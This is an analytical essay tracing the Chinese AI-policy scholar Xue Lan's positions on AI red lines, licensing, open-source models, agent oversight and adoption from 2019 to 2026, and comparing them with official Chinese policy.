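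The red lines don't follow the division exactly. The line on cyberattacks covers serious financial losses, which an insurer or a government can often reimburse. On the other hand, Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could weaken a society's shared understanding of reality. That might happen slowly and be very hard to reverse, yet it looks like the sort of social risk that Xue would leave to each country.

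Somebody therefore has to decide which risks need limits in advance. In the *Science* paper, governments set the acceptable level of risk and developers must prove they are within it. Under the Beijing statement, international auditors would also check each country's rules. Xue has some influence over how China approaches such decisions as a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese AI institutions. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, rather than an agency that governs AI. Chinese officials would make the decision in China, and in 2023 they were strictest about political content. They could extend a category meant for catastrophes to speech they consider a threat to the state.

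Better tests could replace some of this judgement with evidence about what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues caution, though, that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. A model that fails to do something in a test may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. They conclude that regulators need large safety margins. Such margins hold back some models that would have turned out to be harmless, so firm limits do prevent some of the development that Xue wants to protect.

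### Whether registration and spending floors are light

Registration on its own is fairly light. A company tells the government what it is building, and the two can then discuss the risks, which suits Xue's wish to end the game of cat and mouse. Officials would also learn about research that China's 2023 measures exempt. But the Beijing statement combines registration with the power to stop a dangerous model from spreading or operating, which makes it work much like a licence.

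Xue could answer that such rules are a heavy burden for only a few companies. The *Science* paper reserves the closest scrutiny for models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. But that group may not stay small. By the paper's figures, AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply and continue, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $80 million in two years. A threshold based on spending would soon miss dangerous models, whereas one based on capability would catch them but also cover smaller companies and perhaps universities.

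The spending floor is harder to call light, because a company would have to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety whether or not its models come near a red line. The floor may also be easier to meet than it looks. Bengio and colleagues count work on reducing bias and making models robust in new situations, some of which companies would do anyway to sell a better product. A dishonest company could reach one third partly by relabelling such work and spend almost nothing extra, while an honest one could face a large cost. The floor is compatible with Xue's preference for nudges as a joint appeal, but it would not be if governments made it law.

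### Open-source models

Xue's support for open source is the hardest of his positions to reconcile with his firm limits, because others can download, change and run an open-source model themselves. According to Bit Wise, Xue said at the March 2024 roundtable that open source "should be encouraged". He likened current AI work to basic research, which scientists usually share, and suggested that large companies could compete on the products they build from it.

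When the moderator asked about safety, Xue acknowledged the worry that extremist groups could misuse open models, but replied that people who intend to do evil "will always find a way", whether a model is open or closed. He said it matters more to have a system that stops people from abusing technology, and gave biotechnology as another field with a risk of misuse. Determined criminals may well find another route, but an open model can reduce the money and skill needed to do harm. Biotechnology is an awkward example for him because governments restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens as well as punishing people who misuse them.

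Xue was firmer about closed models, saying that regulators need a mechanism to supervise companies' closed-source research. Such supervision would go beyond the 2023 measures. His position would put closed research under supervision while encouraging companies to publish models that nobody can later supervise. The Beijing statement's ways of stopping a dangerous model from spreading would also be of little use once people had copies on their own computers.

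At the same roundtable, Zhang Hongjiang supported open source because outsiders can inspect open models more easily, but said that every future model should pass a safety certification before release. Xue did not take up the suggestion, though he could accept it for models that might cross a red line and still encourage open source for the rest. The check would have to come before publication, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

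## How his emphasis has changed since 2019

Xue argued for light rules in 2019 and first joined a public warning about extreme risks in 2023. Between those years, AI became far more capable, China's leaders began to talk about it differently, and Xue spoke to a wider range of audiences. Any of these could explain why his emphasis changed.

### Privacy and policing

On 17 June 2019 Xue's committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI", including fairness, privacy, safety and agile governance. Most of the text deals with ordinary harms such as biased algorithms and stolen personal data. But under agile governance the committee also called for research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI", according to *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Xue's own comments that day were about data privacy, machine ethics,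 safety and deepfake videos, Zhang Zhihao reported in *China Daily* (*Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, 2019). Li Renhan, another committee member, told the newspaper that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think".

The next month Xue gave an interview in Guangzhou to Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, which ran it as *Privacy vs social good*. Malaysia's *The Star* reprinted it on 20 August as *Old problem of balancing individual rights with social good* (2019). Xue said facial recognition helps to find pickpockets and lost children in crowded cities, and added, "let's not rush to pass judgment". He accepted that it may infringe on privacy but said it also brings a collective benefit. The interviewer mentioned a BBC journalist who had tested China's cameras and evaded capture for only seven minutes. Xue replied that stability was a top concern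 in China and that every country trades some privacy for public safety. His committee's members included the chief executive of Megvii, which sells facial recognition.

In this interview, Xue presents AI as a tool that improves security but reduces privacy. On that view, development and security hardly conflict, because better cameras serve both. In his later warnings, AI itself is the threat, so the two goals can conflict.

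He was also more doubtful about legislation in 2019 than he is now. He told the newspaper that a law is hard to adjust once passed, and that careless laws might restrict the industry. He said government should lay the foundation, but companies and industry associations could handle concrete measures better because they are closer to the technology.

Data was still his main concern a year later. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 10 July 2020, he called data governance "a major challenge" of the era, for AI and for other platforms that handle a lot of information. Minghe Hu and Yujie Xue (2020) reported the remark in *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*, soon after the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies over privacy and human rights.

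In September 2021, when Xue called innovation and governance two wheels, he warned of a public backlash against technology, which could happen without a catastrophe. He told an interviewer from Schwarzman College that his committee's new ethical norms would give companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide. The norms called for permanent human control of AI, which went further than his own warning.

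### The change after ChatGPT

Xue described the change himself on 1 April 2024, in a speech to an academic conference on China's digital economy. He said that in 2020 some technical experts had thought it too early to discuss governance, and "we weren't as concerned" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. ChatGPT, he said, then convinced many experts that AGI might arrive much sooner. He asked, in Geopolitechs's translation, whether AGI could one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He had signed the Beijing red lines three weeks earlier.

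His recollection fits the earlier record fairly well. He can't have been one of the experts who thought governance was premature, because his committee had published principles in 2019. But he seems to have been less concerned about AGI, which the principles covered only in a general sentence about future risks.

He spent much of the same speech on a different worry, that China was falling behind. China had more than 130 large language models, but he said developers had built many of them by putting a new "shell" (套壳) around a foreign open-source model or combining several models. American export bans had cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, Chinese data was low-quality, and the gap with the United States had widened. He blamed a linear approach to innovation that moves from university research to engineering and then to products, without enough contact between the three. His remedies included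 fair competition between private, state-owned and foreign companies, and more openness to foreign talent.

A country that is trying to catch up but worries about losing control of AGI has reasons both to hurry and to be careful. Xue didn't say which should take priority. None of his remedies for China's lag required weaker safety rules, but he didn't discuss what the country should do once its models had caught up.

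The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has both aims in its name. It debuted in February 2025 at an event that Xue's institute co-hosted alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give its Chinese name as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), which puts development before safety. Officials use both orders, so the difference may mean little, but each name suits its audience. The English name resembles those of the foreign safety institutes the network was meant to meet, and the Chinese name follows the domestic formula.

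Singer and colleagues don't think the network is set up to test advanced models itself, though several of its members do such testing. They suggest that one member, an industrial research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, may be there to speak for development. They also think the government backed the network mainly to gain a place in global discussions, while the experts who built it seem genuinely concerned about catastrophe.

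### Agents and adoption

By March 2026 Xue was talking about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as sending messages or changing files. According to the China Development Research Foundation's record of his panel at the China Development Forum in Beijing, he cited researchers who had examined 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the popular agent OpenClaw and found security problems in 36.8 percent of them. The record doesn't separate malicious add-ons from carelessly made ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm they did.

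Xue wanted regulators to move from content safety to behaviour safety (从内容安全向行为安全). China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly concern what a model may write. A filter for forbidden text won't stop an agent from deleting the wrong files or sending somebody's passwords to a thief. He therefore proposed limiting what each agent can access, monitoring it throughout a task, and making sure people can check, interrupt and trace its actions.

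These technical controls are fairly strict, but he placed them under a tiered form of inclusive and prudent regulation. Riskier agents would presumably face tighter rules, though the record does not describe the tiers. He also called for retraining and social security for workers whose jobs agents might affect.

In a speech that a Tsinghua institute published on 30 July 2026, Xue turned to the use of AI in society. He divided AI's development into two halves, first improving the technology and then applying it. Outside a few sectors, he said, there had been "much anticipation but little tangible progress". It was still hard to say who should take responsibility for a mistake in reading medical images, years after AI systems had reportedly begun to do this better than doctors. Californian officials had told him that self-driving trucks were technically ready but that drivers' unions would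 delay them.

Xue concluded that the "central task" of the second half was to build a system of infrastructure, institutions, organisations and public trust around AI. He thought China had an advantage here because its public is fairly positive about the technology. In 2021 he had argued that public trust was a defence against a backlash, and he now saw it as a condition for success as well. He also measured China's position differently. In 2024 he had compared Chinese models with American ones and found them behind, but he now expected the long-term advantage to go to the countries that used AI best.

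In the speech, Xue hardly discussed loss of control, beyond saying that people must keep ultimate decision-making authority. Yet in his *People's Daily* interview, published at about the same time, he called loss of control the most concerning risk.

### Whether technology, politics or the audience explains it

The order of events helps to separate the explanations:

| Theme | Change in technology | Xue | Official line |
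|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of advanced AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Joint paper, October 2023; own speech, April 2024 | Third Plenum, July 2024; Politburo session, April 2025; Xi's speech, July 2026 |
| Behaviour of agents | OpenClaw popular by March 2026 | China Development Forum, March 2026 | Cyberspace Administration initiative on agents, July 2026 |
| Adoption of AI | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Speech published in July 2026 | Politburo session, April 2025 |

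Technology is the best explanation for his turn to extreme risks, because it came first and is the reason he gave. But people in China were already discussing the idea that advanced AI could escape control well before ChatGPT. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI that Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote with six colleagues. Xue's own committee called for human control that same year. So ChatGPT probably did more to change how soon he thought the danger might come than to make him aware of it.

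The leadership's emphasis changed later than Xue's. In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight without specifying the risks. Singer and colleagues note that the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi spoke there of "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the Chinese government had not used about AI before, according to AI Safety in China. He also called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Official accounts of the session did not mention AGI, which Xue had discussed a year earlier.

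Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 was more explicit. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech contained his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. She adds that it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share foreign researchers' concern that an AI system might pursue its own goals.

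In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, suggests that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the country's underlying models as a distant concern while the models lagged. She argues that now they are approaching the frontier, China needs to engage with other countries' fears if it wants to lead. Her account may well explain the leaders' thinking, but it doesn't fit Xue, who warned about human survival in the same speech where he described many Chinese models as foreign ones in a new shell.

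Xue wasn't defying the government in 2024. It had already made the dangers of advanced AI safe to discuss, though it hadn't yet settled on a view. In autumn 2023, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative and signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The official line fits his emphasis on adoption better. At the April 2025 session, more than a year before Xue's speech came out, Xi called for AI development driven by applications and drawing on China's data and complete industrial system. Xue based his case on academic studies of how technology and society shape each other, a natural subject for a scholar of innovation policy, so he may have reached the same view independently. He spoke about agents four months before the Cyberspace Administration released its initiative, though officials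 may already have been drafting it.

Xue does not simply tailor his message to his audience by stressing catastrophe abroad and growth at home. He raised human survival at a Chinese academic conference in 2024, and in August 2026 he discussed self-improving AI on Chinese television. According to Yicai, he said there that AI differs from nuclear weapons because people fully know what nuclear weapons can do. At a meeting about existential risk in Washington, he advised regulators to avoid heavy punishment. A change of audience also doesn't easily explain the difference between his 2024 and 2026 speeches on the digital economy, because he appears to have given both at the same annual conference.

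The purpose of each occasion seems to affect whether he stresses development or security. In the July speech he mentioned Mythos, a frontier model, as an example of rapid progress that would not by itself transform society. In his October 2026 essay on global governance, also for a Chinese audience, he used Mythos as an example of danger, because it can find large-scale cybersecurity weaknesses on its own. He wrote that the shortage of shared safety tests and standards was "not an academic problem but a survival problem" (不是学术问题，而是生存问题). These statements are compatible, but neither alone gives a good idea of his priorities.

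### What his statements show about his beliefs

Logogram offers a sensible rule for reading Chinese experts. They generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and sometimes repeat a message whether or not they agree with it. But where the leadership has not yet settled its position, they have considerable freedom, and what they choose to say is some evidence of what they think.

By this rule, Xue's April 2024 speech is better evidence of his beliefs than his *People's Daily* interview, which took place just after Xi had spoken of loss of control. The speech is also more credible because it included blunt remarks about Chinese models, which flattered nobody. His 2019 defence of facial recognition is harder to interpret. He may have believed it, but the chair of a government committee could hardly have criticised police cameras to a Hong Kong newspaper.

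The setting in which Xue appears can also change quickly. On 27 April 2026 he appeared in a *People's Daily* series on studying and applying Xi Jinping Thought, and soon afterwards he was on Capitol Hill with Senator Sanders. In his October essay he praised Xi's proposals as having great strategic significance, but such praise is little evidence of his own views. His detailed suggestions are better evidence, because general loyalty did not require them. He wanted the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July, to devote its first working groups to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control. He also doubted whether the United Nations' strict procedures could keep up with AI, although China officially wants the UN at the centre of global governance.

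Logogram also suspects that some experts discuss AI safety largely to look like farsighted members of a global elite, especially when their interest is recent and superficial. This seems less likely in Xue's case, because he has worked on AI governance since at least 2019 and has repeatedly discussed extreme risks since 2023. International recognition could still be part of his motive.

Even when Xue uses official language, he may not be repeating the government. On 20 November 2026, after the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the *21st Century Business Herald* headlined an interview with him "AI governance is a global public good" (AI治理是全球公共产品). According to AI Safety in China, the Chinese government first called AI a global public good at the Politburo session of April 2025. But Xue had led the drafting of a July 2024 report that applied the phrase to AI safety. Xi used the phrase to mean that the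 technology should benefit all humanity, including poorer countries, whereas Xue's report was about protection from AI's dangers.
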